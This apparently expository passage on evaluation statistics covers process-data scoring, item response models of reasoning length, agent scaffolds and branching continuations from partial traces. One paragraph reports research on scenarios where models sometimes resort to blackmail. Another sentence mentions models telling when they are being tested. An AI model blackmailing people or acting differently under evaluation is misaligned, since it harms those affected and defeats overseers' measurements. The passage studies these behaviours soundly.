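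The rankings improved at every sample size. Zhang and colleagues compared the rankings by estimated and true ability using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. With 2,000 people, τ rose from about 0.45 to over 0.60. The error fell substantially in the middle 80% of the ability range. Both scores had larger errors in the top and bottom 10%, as expected if scores are still pulled towards the middle.

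A second experiment used 2,000 people and tests of 2 to 20 items. The process data cut the mean squared error by more than half. On a seven-item test, τ rose from 0.5 to 0.7. These gains depend on how strongly ability affected the simulated behaviour, so we can't infer from them how much real logs would help.

### Results on the PIAAC test

For a test on real people, Zhang and colleagues used PIAAC data from the United Kingdom, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. They kept the 2,304 people who had attempted all 14 problem-solving items. Nobody knows these people's true abilities, so the researchers split the items at random into two sets of seven. They scored each person on the first set, with and without process data, and compared both scores with an ability estimate based on outcomes from the second set. They did this for 50 random splits, using two to seven items from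 the first set.

The scores with process data agreed better with the held-out items at every test length. With two items, their median squared distance from the held-out estimate was about the same as that of outcome scores from five items. The 2021 preprint by Zhang and colleagues had claimed that one item with process data could replace three without it. Squared distance slightly favors the new scores, because scores that vary less tend to lie closer to a noisy reference. Kendall's τ, which doesn't have this problem, also improved. Four items with process data ranked people at least about as well as seven items without it.

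The process-based score was much closer to the held-out results for people whom the two methods ranked very differently, whichever method ranked them higher. For people whom both methods ranked alike, the two scores predicted those results about equally well.

Agreement between two halves of a test is evidence of reliability, meaning that measuring the same people again would give similar results, but not that the scores are free of bias. Suppose that success on every item depends partly on skill with a mouse, which the test isn't meant to measure. Mouse skill then raises a person's results in both halves. A score that rewarded mouse skill would predict the held-out results better than a perfect measure of problem-solving ability would, so the contamination would look like an improvement in this comparison.

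### Who gained and who lost

To see what the new score rewards, Zhang and colleagues recalculated both scores from all 14 items and read the logs of the 20 people whose two scores differed most, ten in each direction.

The ten people who rose had often come close to solving an item. On an item that asked for an email to a list of people, several wrote the right content and filled in the right recipients, but moved on without clicking "Send". On another, four of the ten sorted the emails in the inbox instead of those in the "Saved" folder. Scoring only the outcomes gives such people the same credit on these items as those who had no idea what to do.

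Most of the ten who fell had solved some items by slow methods. Some read every entry in a long spreadsheet instead of searching or sorting it. Others typed a long list of recipients instead of clicking "Reply to all". A few performed many steps that the task did not require.

Twenty extreme cases can't show how the method treats a typical test taker. Park and colleagues studied individual actions more systematically, using data from 1,996 Americans who took the same test. They added 2,025 terms to the Rasch model, one for each action on each item. Each term also reflected when the action occurred and what came before it. Their prior gave each term an equal chance of being negligible or important. After accounting for ability and difficulty, they found that only 126 terms (6.2%) were clearly associated with success or failure.

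Some of these associations are nearly circular. One item asks how many blues CDs a shop has in stock, and the strongest predictor of success is choosing the correct number from a menu. A log of the final choice adds almost no information beyond the outcome. Park and colleagues put five of the 14 items in this group, where most of the informative actions are final choices. In another five items, the informative actions are spread through the intermediate steps. On the party item, for example, dragging unrelated emails was associated with failure. The remaining four items are mixed.

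Park and colleagues searched for actions that help predict the outcome of the same item even after accounting for ability. These actions mostly show how that one attempt went. Zhang and colleagues instead used behaviour that predicts success on other items, because only that can be evidence of ability.

### Should the method of solution count?

Raising the score of someone who forgot to click "Send" seems reasonable, since the log shows they had most of the skills the item requires. Lowering the score of someone who got the right answer slowly is harder to justify. Zhang and colleagues discuss both sides. In the PIAAC data, people who used efficient strategies also did better on other tasks, so strategy is evidence of ability. Psychometricians already use response times similarly. But test takers may not know that anything besides the answer counts. A person who checks every row of a spreadsheet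 may just be careful, and has done what the instructions asked.

Telling test takers about the scoring would be fairer, but it could change their behaviour. The regressions estimate how searching and sorting relate to ability among people who have no special reason to search or sort. If test takers knew that these actions raised their scores, those with less ability could perform them too, and the actions would become weaker evidence of ability.

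The OECD paper describes a five-level scale, devised by Yoav Bergner and Alina von Davier, for how central the process is to what a test claims to measure. At the first level, the process is irrelevant once the outcome is known, as when a student adds two numbers. At the second, it helps to interpret the outcome, such as by showing whether a student was making an effort. At the third, it affects the score, so a student who runs the right experiments in a virtual laboratory can earn more than one who finds the answer by haphazard trial and error. At the two highest levels, the process is what the test measures. Large surveys have mostly used the process at the second level. The procedure of Zhang and colleagues lets the process change the score, as at the third level, but it assigns credit using a regression on features that are hard to interpret, rather than expert judgment.

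Zhang and colleagues suggest using the method for short classroom tests, because teachers want quick feedback and a long test would be a burden. For high-stakes exams, they call for separate work on validity, including whether the method is fair to different groups of people.

### When local independence fails

The fairness problem and the proof both depend on the assumption of local independence. The logs may reflect many traits besides ability, but this alone does no harm. In a small simulation, Zhang and colleagues let an irrelevant trait influence the action sequences but not the outcomes, and the trait didn't affect the final scores. The regressions gave it no weight because it didn't help predict success on any item.

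The method has a problem when a trait other than ability affects both behaviour and outcomes. If mouse skill helps people succeed on item 1 and also shows in their clicks elsewhere, those clicks predict Y even among people of equal ability. T then becomes a mixture of ability and mouse skill. Outcome scores already reward mouse skill wherever it helps people succeed, but the process-based score can reward it further because each sign of it in the logs counts as a sign of ability. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a failure of local independence would probably introduce some bias, and they say that no practical diagnostic exists for checking the assumptions against data. They recommend repeating the comparison with held-out items to gauge the gain in reliability, but that check would not detect a trait that affects both halves of the test.

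Research on differential item functioning provides some evidence that the assumption fails on this test. Differential item functioning occurs when people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of success on an item. A difference in the groups' average scores does not establish it, since the groups may differ in ability. Differential item functioning is a reason to examine what the item measures, but it does not prove that the item is unfair, as Wallin and Huang (2026) point out in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of the field.

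Chen, Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data*, looked for such differences among 8,398 people from 17 countries who had answered 13 of the PIAAC items. They compared people above and below the age of 47 and found differences on 12 of the 13 items. On the party item, older people's odds of success were about 42% of those of younger people with the same estimated ability. Local independence could fail in this way because a person's age, and whatever skills go with it, stay the same from one item to the next and probably show in how the person uses a computer.

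These results depend on the ability estimates, which Chen and colleagues calculated as if all 13 items were fair. Wallin and Huang illustrate the difficulty with a five-item example. At equal ability, two groups perform equally on the first three items, but the second group has advantages of 0.6 and 0.8 log odds on the fourth and fifth. A researcher who wrongly assumes that the fifth item is fair would conclude from the same data that the second group is more able by 0.8 and that the first three items are biased against it by 0.8. Both accounts fit the outcomes equally well, so choosing between them requires outside knowledge about which items are fair or an assumption about how the unfairness is spread across items.

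Chen and colleagues then used the logs to reduce the differences. For each affected item, they weighted and combined the process features into one number that stands in for an unwanted trait, such as unfamiliarity with the interface. They chose the weights so that, once the model included ability and this number, adding a person's group improved its predictions as little as possible. They then re-estimated everyone's ability with the new model. They used people's groups to set the weights, but not in the final scoring formula.

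On the party item, their estimate for age was closely related to whether people moved emails by dragging and dropping. Of those who did, 74.4% succeeded, compared with 26.3% of those who did not. Chen and colleagues suggest that older people may have been less used to dragging, or that the small text and closely spaced folders made mistakes more likely. Both explanations are plausible, but a correlation with dragging doesn't establish either. Wallin and Huang warn that adjusting for a recorded behaviour can shrink a group difference even if the behaviour did not cause the difference. Logged steps can also be ambiguous, since a quick response may reflect fluency, guessing or a lack of interest.

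The correction can also reduce precision. An item's features predict its outcome perfectly, so a model that used all of them would remove the group differences but also nearly all of the outcome's information about ability. Even a single combination of features can remove much of that information. Chen and colleagues measured the loss with Fisher information, which is higher when an outcome narrows down a person's ability more. In the logistic model, correcting the party item for age reduced its information from 0.834 to 0.195. For an item about ordering a book, the figure fell from 0.507 to 0.007. A simpler linear model showed no such loss. In simulations, where Chen and colleagues knew the true abilities, the correction greatly reduced the bias between groups. They did not know the true abilities in the PIAAC data, so they could not check whether the corrected scores were less biased.

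## Estimating a model's ability from features of its traces

Item response theory also works when the test takers are AI models, each with a latent ability θ. Evaluators already use it to score models from a small part of a benchmark, but they usually estimate θ from outcomes alone and ignore the traces.

The simplest feature of a trace is its length. In *Latency-Response Theory Model*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) count the tokens a model writes before its final answer and use the count much as psychometricians use a person's response time. Including the count makes ability estimates more precise on average, but it can mislead evaluators about a model whose reasoning is unusually short.

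### A joint model of correctness and length

For one model working on one item, write Y for the outcome and L for the length of the reasoning. Besides its ability θ, each model has a second latent trait, its speed v. A fast model writes less. The equations are

P(Y = 1) = Φ(aθ + b)

log L = ω − cv + e

correlation(θ, v) = ρ

The first equation is an ordinary item response model, with the cumulative normal distribution Φ in place of the logistic curve. A larger b here means an easier item. In the second equation, ω reflects how much reasoning the item usually takes, c is how strongly length depends on speed, and e is normal noise with variance λ. Across models, θ and v follow a joint normal distribution, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Given θ and v, all outcomes and lengths are assumed to be independent.

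Xu and colleagues first estimate ρ and the item parameters from all the models together. Then, for each model, they find the most probable pair of θ and v given its outcomes and lengths. Length does not appear in the first equation, so it can affect the ability estimate only through ρ.

### Why the correlation shortens confidence intervals

Before an evaluator sees any data on a model, the model's ability has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the evaluator learns the model's speed v, the mean becomes ρv and the variance becomes 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between ability and speed. With ρ = −0.8, knowing the speed reduces the variance to 0.36, even without any outcomes.

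Outcomes then narrow the estimate further. For long tests, Xu and colleagues derive the precision of θ, which is one divided by its variance:

precision = 1/(1 − ρ²) + I

Here, I is the Fisher information from the outcomes, which grows with every item. When ρ is 0, the first term is 1 and the formula reduces to the one for outcomes alone. The formula treats v as known, which is nearly right when there are dozens of lengths to average.

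In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the average item has a = 0.75. If a model solves such an item half the time, the item adds about 0.36 to I. With ρ = −0.8, knowing the speed raises the first term from 1 to 2.78, which adds as much to I as about five such items. This shortens confidence intervals by about 15% on a test of 10 such items, 4% on a test of 50 and 1% on a test of 200. In the simulations, the advantage over outcomes alone also shrank as the test grew from 20 to 200 items and as ρ weakened from −0.8 to −0.2.

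### Results on mathematics benchmarks

For real data, Xu and colleagues ran more than 80 open-weight models, most with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, on four sets of competition mathematics problems: MATH500 (500 questions), AMC23 (40), AIME24 (30) and AIME25 (30). They used two prompts and counted each combination of model and prompt as a separate test taker. After they dropped the test takers that answered nothing correctly, 138 remained.

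The estimated ρ was strongly negative on all four benchmarks, so the models that reasoned at greater length tended to be more able. The correlation was stronger on the harder benchmarks.

To test predictions, they pooled the three smaller benchmarks into 100 items. They fitted the item parameters on 100 test takers, then estimated the abilities of 28 others from four fifths of the items and predicted their outcomes on the rest. The mean absolute error was 0.183 with trace lengths and 0.269 without. This gain is much larger than the precision formula suggests for 80 items, so most of it probably comes from something other than better ability estimates, such as better item parameters. Mean absolute error also favours overconfident predictions. If a model solves an item 80% of the time, the correct prediction of 0.8 has an average error of 0.32, while a prediction of 1 has an average error of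 0.2.

Another experiment chose items adaptively, starting with ten and then adding whichever item would be most informative about the model. At most test lengths, the estimates that used trace lengths were closer to the final estimates from all 100 items. When Xu and colleagues split MATH500 into five sets of 100 questions, using trace lengths also reduced the variance of a model's estimate across the sets by 14%. But neither comparison uses an independent measure of ability. A score based on length alone could also approach its final value quickly and agree across subsets, because a model that writes long traces on some questions tends to write them on others.

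The rankings changed mostly among models with similar numbers of correct answers, and longer reasoning generally moved a model up. On AIME25, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 solved 15 questions with an average of 5,168 tokens, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 solved 14 with an average of 5,922. The Thinking model ranked higher on outcomes alone, but the Instruct model ranked higher under the joint model. A difference of one question out of 30 is well within the noise, so neither order is clearly right. Length alone didn't determine the ranking, since Qwen3-32B also solved 14 questions, with an average of 8,333 tokens, but ranked below both under either method.

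### A model that is brief and right

Unlike Rao-Blackwellisation, adding lengths in this way changes the mean of an estimate at some values of θ. Given a model's θ and v, its lengths depend only on v, so they are evidence about θ only through ρ, which describes how ability and speed are related across the population of models. The gain therefore depends on an assumption about that population. If the assumption is right, using lengths cannot increase the squared error averaged over all models, but it can increase the squared error for some of them.

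If ρ = −0.8, models with v = 1, one standard deviation faster than average, have an average ability of −0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6. Suppose one of these models has a true ability θ of 0.4, two standard deviations above that average. Suppose also that its outcomes give an unbiased estimate of θ with a variance of 0.36, about what eight average items would give, and that the evaluator knows its speed exactly.

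Models of this speed also have a variance of 0.36, so the evaluator gives the outcomes and the population average equal weight. The estimate averages 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.2, so a better-than-average model appears to be below average.

| | Outcomes only | Outcomes and length |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate for this model (true value 0.4) | 0.29 | −0.20 |
| Mean squared error for this model | 0.21 | 0.45 |
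| Reported standard error | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| How often the 95% interval contains the true value | 97% | 78% |
| Mean squared error averaged over all models | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The average error over all models falls by about a third, but the error for this model more than doubles. Its confidence interval is narrower and excludes its true ability more often. A weak model that writes a lot has an error in the opposite direction. With v = −1 and a true ability of −0.4, its estimate averages 0.2.

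Estimates from outcomes alone are also biased, since every model's estimate is pulled towards 0. Adding trace lengths reduces the average bias among models of the same ability, because for most of them the length moves the estimate towards their true ability. But it increases the bias for models whose lengths are unusual for their ability. The guarantee that Zhang and colleagues proved for process data also applies only to the average over people of equal ability, so a person with unusual habits can still get a score that is too low on average.

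With ten times as many items, the bias in the example shrinks from −0.6 to about −0.11. But the joint model helps most on short tests, where it can also be most wrong about an individual model. In an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, underestimating a concise model's ability could be a serious mistake.

### Training for shorter reasoning

A developer can change how much a model writes far more easily than a person can change how fast they think. The strong negative correlation probably depends a lot on how developers were training models at the time. Xu and colleagues point out that the training of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 encouraged long reasoning, and their sample mixes reasoning models like these with older models like Llama 2.

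If a developer trains one model to reach the same answers in fewer tokens, its speed v rises but its ability θ stays the same. The correlation between speed and ability across the 138 test takers hardly changes, so the model's estimated ability falls, by 0.4 for each extra unit of speed in the example above.

If every developer shortens reasoning by the same proportion, a newly fitted ρ doesn't change, because v only measures speed relative to other models. But an evaluator who keeps the old item parameters will underrate all the new models. If the amount of shortening varies and is unrelated to ability, the correlation weakens. For instance, if shortening adds as much variance to speed as there was before, ρ goes from −0.8 to −0.57, and the share of the variance in ability that speed explains falls from 64% to 32%. If developers shorten the reasoning of their strongest models most, ρ could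 reach zero or turn positive, and an evaluator who still used the old correlation would raise the ability estimates of the wrong models.

If length counts towards a ranking, a developer can move a model up by making it write more. Part of the variation in length may also come from the prompts, since one of the two in the study asks the model to be "clear and concise" and the other asks it to think step by step.

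Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some models reason at length on hard items and still get them wrong, which may violate the assumption that ρ is the same for all models. They also cut off reasoning at 10,240 tokens. A run that reaches this limit counts as very long and will usually fail, so length and outcome on the same item are linked in a way the equations don't account for.

### Models as a population of test takers

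The PIAAC survey samples adults from defined national populations, whereas AI models in an evaluation are not a random sample from any population. The mean, the spread and ρ depend on which models the evaluator includes, so adding a dozen old models can change the score of a new one.

There are also far fewer models than people. Zhang and colleagues had 2,304 test takers, and their method sometimes made estimates worse in simulations with only a few hundred. Small samples also make item parameters harder to estimate. If every model fails an item, or if the item perfectly separates strong models from weak ones, its estimated parameters tend towards infinity. With 50 test takers, Xu and colleagues found that parameters estimated from outcomes alone were unusable, while adding lengths kept them within reasonable bounds. With 75, the outcome-only estimates were slightly better, and with 100 or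 more the two methods gave similar results.

The 138 test takers are also not independent. Many are the same model under two prompts, and about a third of the listed models have Qwen or QwQ in their names. Related models share training data and often copy each other's outputs, so they probably share habits as well as strengths. As a rough guide, 138 models in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, would estimate a population average about as well as 25 independent models. Xu and colleagues assume that the models are independent, and suggest giving each family its own starting distribution as an extension. This could account for similarities within a family, but not for a trait that nearly all current models share, such as an ability to tell when they are being tested.

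An evaluator can reset a model and rerun it on the same item as often as the budget allows, whereas a person taking a test remembers the items they have already tried. With enough runs and items, the evaluator can estimate a model's performance from that model's outcomes alone, without using data from other models.

But, as with success rates, more runs on the same items do not replace more items. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) tries treating each repeated attempt at a task as a separate observation with the success probability that the item response model predicts. Under this assumption, 20 runs on each of 10 items that a model solves half the time provide as much information about θ as one run on each of 200 such items. However, a model may be better or worse at a particular item than the item response model predicts, and repeated runs do not average that out.

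### Separating the model from its scaffold

An agent's trace also depends on its scaffold. One scaffold may make the model plan before each command, and another may limit it to a few large edits. The same model will then produce traces with different lengths and kinds of actions.

Ge and colleagues separate the two contributions for outcomes. They write an agent's chance of success as

P(Y = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₘ + θₛ − b)))

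where θₘ is the ability of the language model, θₛ is the contribution of the scaffold and b is the difficulty of the task. They fitted this to public results from four benchmarks of coding and command-line tasks. The split lets them combine leaderboards that have few agents in common, because the same models and scaffolds often reappear in different pairings.

It also predicts how agents will do when their model and scaffold each appeared in the data, but not together. Ge and colleagues measured how often a success by such an agent received a higher predicted probability than a failure. On SWE-Bench Verified this happened 93% of the time, compared with 85% when they predicted from each task's average success rate. An item response model that had seen the held-out results reached 95%.

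Good predictions don't show that model and scaffold abilities add up in this way. When Ge and colleagues replaced the sum with the larger or the smaller of the two abilities, a related test gave almost the same accuracy (0.937 instead of 0.939, where 0.5 is chance). They also found a correlation of 0.974 between model abilities estimated from the full Terminal-Bench 2.0 data and those estimated from runs on a single scaffold, but a high correlation was likely because the full data include those runs and the average model had been tested on only about three scaffolds.

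Of the 72 scaffolds, 46 appear only once, so we can't tell from the data whether the scaffold was good or the model happened to do well. Ge and colleagues warn that the additive split may also stop working as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds. A model tuned for one set of tools could do much better with those tools than we would predict by adding the two separate abilities.

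The split uses information from other models to provide a starting estimate of a new agent's ability. Across 30 held-out agents, this estimate had an average error of 0.79 before the agents attempted any tasks. Without it, choosing tasks at random took about 10 tasks to do as well. By about 40 tasks, the methods performed similarly, for the same reason that trace lengths matter less on long tests.

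Ge and colleagues use outcomes and task descriptions, but not traces. One could extend their approach to trace lengths by giving the scaffold its own effect on speed. Otherwise, any extra length that the scaffold adds to the traces would count as evidence of the model's ability.

### Applying the psychometric method to AI traces

No published study appears to have applied the procedure of Zhang and colleagues to AI traces. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It uses the traces of past agents to choose a small set of coding tasks for testing new agents. A language model summarises each old trace, including the files the agent explored and the edits it made. The summaries adjust the tasks' difficulty and discrimination while the item response model is being trained.

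Duan and colleagues ran a new agent on 10% of the tasks and predicted its score on the full benchmark. Their average error across four versions of SWE-Bench was 4.1 percentage points, lower than that of earlier item response methods. But they fit the agent's ability to its outcomes, with an optional contribution from the trace-based model, so two agents with the same outcomes on the chosen tasks would normally get the same ability estimate even if they worked differently. The adjustments also use a run's summary to help explain that run's outcome, which Zhang and colleagues were careful to avoid.

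A direct test of their procedure would need many varied models, all using the same scaffold so that their logs record the same kinds of actions. The features should come from logged actions, such as how many files an agent opens before its first edit or whether it runs the tests before submitting. With perhaps a hundred models, an evaluator could not reliably fit dozens of features per item, so it would make sense to choose a few in advance. The regressions would predict success on each item from behaviour on the other items, as in the original method. The evaluator should score each model using regressions fitted without any models from the same family, since a close relative's results could otherwise make the features look more informative than they are.

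The evaluator could then check the scores more thoroughly than anyone can with human test takers, by running each model many times on a few hundred separate items. This would give a precise reference for each model's ability, instead of the seven held-out items used in the PIAAC comparison. Comparing the new scores with this reference would show whether they were systematically too low for some models, such as those that take few steps.

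The evaluator could also change how a model works while trying to keep its ability the same, for example by asking it to make fewer tool calls. If its success rate on the reference items stays the same but its process-based score changes, the score reflects working style. Such styles may be stable enough to matter, since *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses psychometric methods to derive behavioural profiles from agent traces and attributes them to the underlying models. It also finds that the profiles shift between model generations, so regressions fitted on one generation would need rechecking on the next.

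## Exact conditioning with token probabilities and repeated continuations

The methods for latent ability use data from many test takers to learn how behaviour relates to success. An evaluator who only wants the success rate of one system can sometimes skip that step and get the conditional expectation from the system itself. The evaluator can use the probabilities a language model computes for every possible next token before it picks one, or restart the model repeatedly from the middle of a run and count how often it succeeds.

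### Scoring an answer by its probability

Suppose a multiple-choice item tells the model to reply with only one letter, so that the choice of letter is the only source of randomness. If the model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.7, a sampled answer scores 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.21. Miller recommends recording 0.7 as the score instead. Because 0.7 is the exact expected score on that item, only the variance between items remains.

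The probability has to describe the system the evaluator means to test. Temperature changes the probabilities, so the evaluator has to read them at the temperature the system will use. If the model can write the correct letter in several ways, such as with or without a space in front, the evaluator has to add up their probabilities.

Most evaluations of current models let the model reason before it answers. If z is the reasoning and q(z) is the probability that the model then answers correctly, the success rate is the average of q(z) over all the reasoning the model might have written, but a single run provides only one z. Recording q(z) instead of whether the answer was correct still gives an unbiased estimate of the success rate, and it removes the noise from sampling an answer after the reasoning is finished. The variation in q(z) between traces remains.

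In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) use q(z) to train models. They sample the reasoning, append the reference answer from the dataset and use the probability the model gives that answer as the reward. They prove, using Rao-Blackwellisation, that the resulting training signal has no more variance than one that uses sampled answers.

The size of the reduction depends on how much the answer can still vary once the reasoning is complete. Suppose q(z) is 0.99 for half the traces and 0.01 for the other half. The variance of the outcome is 0.25, and recording q(z) instead removes only 0.0099 of it, or about 4%. Long reasoning often ends by stating the answer, so the final answer varies little after that.

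The proof also assumes that only one string counts as correct. If a model may write the correct answer as either 8/5 or 1.6, the probability of 8/5 alone understates its success rate. Zhou and colleagues found that one reference answer was enough for training, but an evaluator would have to add the probabilities of all acceptable answers.

### Lower temperature and shorter reasoning

Setting the temperature to 0 to remove the variation between traces can bias the score, and it also shifts variance from within items to between them. In another of Miller's examples, success rates on true-or-false items range evenly from 1/3 to 1, so the average is 2/3. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, which is correct on the three quarters of items where its success rate was above one half. The score rises to 3/4, and adding runs or items would not remove this bias. Temperature 0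 is appropriate only if the evaluator wants to measure how the system performs at that setting.

Skipping the reasoning has the same problem. *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025) finds that models' outputs vary more in length and log-probability when the models reason first. It proposes a training method that mixes in a signal computed without reasoning, which adds some bias but reduces variance. That can be worthwhile in training, but an evaluator who turns off the reasoning is measuring a different system. In Zhou and colleagues' results for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, turning off thinking mode lowers accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro from 52.0% to 46.1%, but raises accuracy on its engineering questions from 27.0% to 35.9%. The bias therefore differs between subjects, so an evaluator can't correct for it by adding a constant.

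Stopping the reasoning once the answer seems settled also changes the result. On 387 questions, *VERS* (2026) prompts a model for its current answer after every paragraph and treats the answer as settled when four in a row agree. This happens after a median of about 540 tokens. Returning the settled answer then lowers accuracy by 13.7 percentage points. Ending the reasoning there but letting the model write its own final answer lowers accuracy by 3.9 points.

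### Conditioning one token at a time

Token probabilities are more useful for quantities that split into one term per token. One such quantity is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one language model, p, differs from another, q. Developers use it in training to keep a model close to an earlier version. The KL divergence is the average of log(p(text)/q(text)) over all texts sampled from p, and the usual estimate averages this log ratio over a finite sample of them.

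The log ratio for a text is a sum of one term per token. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) replaces each term with its average over all the tokens p could have generated at that point. This needs only the two models' next-token probabilities, which the programs already compute, so the amount of computation grows at the same rate as before.

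They tested the method by estimating the divergence between a version of GPT-2 that they had trained to write positive film reviews and the model they started from. They sampled 4,000 texts for each of 512 prompts. Both estimates averaged 6.76. With one text per prompt, the new estimate reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, which cut the variance by about half. Using the new estimate in training also made the results more consistent across five repetitions. According to Paxton, explicit uses of Rao-Blackwellisation in training language models are only beginning.

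Amini and colleagues also presented a proof that their estimate never has more variance than the usual one. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* that its variance can be higher, although the estimate is still unbiased. Vieira and Cotterell co-wrote both papers. The method conditions each term on a different stretch of text, so the sum is not a conditional expectation of the whole estimate. As with the coin flip and its opposite, replacing the terms one at a time can remove a correlation that was cancelling noise.

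Suppose model q writes AA, AB, BA and BB equally often, and model p writes AA, BA and BB equally often but never AB. Every text from p then has the same log ratio, log(4/3) = 0.288, so the usual estimate is exact after a single text. The first letter always adds 0.057 to the token-by-token estimate. After an A, p always writes another A while q writes A or B equally often, so the second letter adds 0.693. After a B, both models write A or B equally often, so the second letter adds 0. The estimate is therefore 0.750 a third of the time and 0.057 otherwise. It still averages 0.288, but its variance is no longer zero.

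Re and colleagues nevertheless found lower variance for this kind of quantity in every setting they tested. Their general method starts with any function that guesses the final value from the text so far, then corrects the guess token by token. The ideal guess is the conditional expectation of the final value, which would bring the variance to zero. For an evaluation, this expectation would be the probability of success from each partial trace (the trace up to a chosen point). Nobody knows these probabilities on a long task, but an evaluator can estimate them by running the system again from that point.

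### Continuations from a partial trace

A continuation is a fresh completion of a run, sampled from the end of a partial trace. Write H for a partial trace and V(H) for the probability that the system succeeds from there. Given H, each of m continuations succeeds with probability V(H), so the fraction A that succeed has the conditional mean

E[A | H] = V(H)

If the system under test produced H in an ordinary run, averaging over H gives

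E[A] = E[V(H)] = success rate

The estimate is therefore unbiased for any m, even m = 1, which is an ordinary run. The evaluator doesn't need to understand the trace or train a model to predict its outcome.

The evaluator must choose the branching point without looking at the outcome. In the example of an agent that picks a good or bad plan, with success rates of 90% and 10%, 86% of successful runs used the good plan. An evaluator who continued only the partial traces of successful runs would get an average of 0.86 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.1 = 0.79, far above the true success rate of 0.42.

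Continuing partial traces from another model also gives a wrong estimate of a model's own success rate. In *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 mathematics problems that it almost never solved, giving it the beginnings of successful solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Its success rate rose roughly linearly, from about 0 with none of the solution to about 1 with all of it. The increase measures how much the borrowed reasoning helps, and only the rate with none of the solution estimates Qwen's own success rate.

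Even small edits to a reasoning trace can affect the results. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into models' reasoning in scenarios where the models sometimes resort to blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other traces had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail, but sentences with similar meanings that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects.

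Researchers already use continuations to train process verifiers, models that predict whether a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* that, as with repeated runs of an item, no unbiased estimate based only on the outcomes can have lower variance than the fraction of continuations that succeed.

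Sun and colleagues get around this limit by also using continuations from the next step. The probability of success at one step equals the average probability of success at the next, so an estimate from the next step also helps estimate the current one. Training data for a verifier usually includes continuations from every step, so combining them requires no new runs. In their simulation, combining the estimates made eight continuations about as precise as ten.

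### The best number of continuations

Let V_b be the variance of V(H) between partial traces, and let V_w be the average variance of the outcome within them, E[V(H)(1 − V(H))]. By the law of total variance, the average of m continuations from one partial trace has variance

V_b + V_w/m

Suppose a partial trace costs c1 and each continuation costs c2. A budget B pays for B/(c1 + m·c2) partial traces with m continuations each. The variance of the overall estimate is then

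(V_b + V_w/m)(c1 + m·c2) / B

Multiplying out the numerator gives

c1·V_b + c2·V_w + m·c2·V_b + c1·V_w/m

The first two terms do not depend on m. The last two have a fixed product, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

m = √(c1·V_w / (c2·V_b))

In the two-plan example, V_b is 0.1536 and V_w is 0.09. Suppose reaching a plan takes 4 units of compute and carrying it out takes 1. The formula gives m = 1.5, so the evaluator should compare one and two continuations. With the same total compute, using two reduces the variance by only about 2%.

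Suppose instead that the partial trace explains only 0.05 of the 0.2436 total variance, and that generating it takes 9 units of compute while each continuation takes 1. The formula gives m = 5.9, and six continuations per partial trace cut the variance almost in half. The table shows the variance relative to ordinary runs with the same compute budget.

| Continuations per partial trace | Two plans, costs 4 and 1 | Outcome decided late, costs 9 and 1 |
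|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 1.38 | 0.51 |
| 12 | 2.12 | 0.57 |

Continuations help when the partial trace accounts for much more of the cost than of the variance. In the two-plan example, it accounts for 80% of the cost and 63% of the variance, so there is little to gain. In the other example, it accounts for 90% of the cost and only 21% of the variance, so there is more to gain. If the two shares are equal, one continuation per partial trace (m = 1) is best. Too many continuations can make the estimate noisier than it would have been if the same money had been spent on new runs.

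The gain is smaller when the evaluator wants to estimate performance on a wider population of items. Suppose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, partial traces explain a fifth of the within-item variance, and the costs are again 9 and 1. On a fixed set of items, using six continuations per partial trace halves the variance. If new items are available at no extra cost, each partial trace can come from a new item, and the between-item variance of 1/12 is added to V_b. The best number of continuations then falls to three, and the variance reduction falls to 23%.

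An evaluator can also give more continuations to the partial traces with the most uncertain outcomes. For a fixed total, the best number of continuations for each is proportional to √(V(H)(1 − V(H))). A partial trace with a 50% chance of success should get about five times as many as one with a 1% chance. Wang and colleagues derive a similar rule for choosing where to restart a model in training. In an evaluation, the evaluator should set these numbers using separate pilot runs, because the average will be biased if they stop continuing a trace whenever the results look good.

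### When the outcome becomes clear

The best branching point depends on how the probability of success changes during a run. *TRACE* (Zou, Wang et al., 2026) shows that the remaining variance, V(H)(1 − V(H)), equals the expected sum of the squared changes in that probability over the rest of the run. A single decision that moves the probability from 0.5 to either 0 or 1 contributes 0.25 to the variance, and tokens that leave it unchanged contribute nothing, however many there are. A good branching point therefore comes late in the run but before the largest changes.

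In some runs these changes come late. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, sampled continuations throughout the incorrect traces of two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems. In most of these traces, the model had almost no chance of success from the start. In some others, the model could have recovered until a particular step, after which almost every continuation failed. That step came at a median of 70% of the way through the trace for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one.

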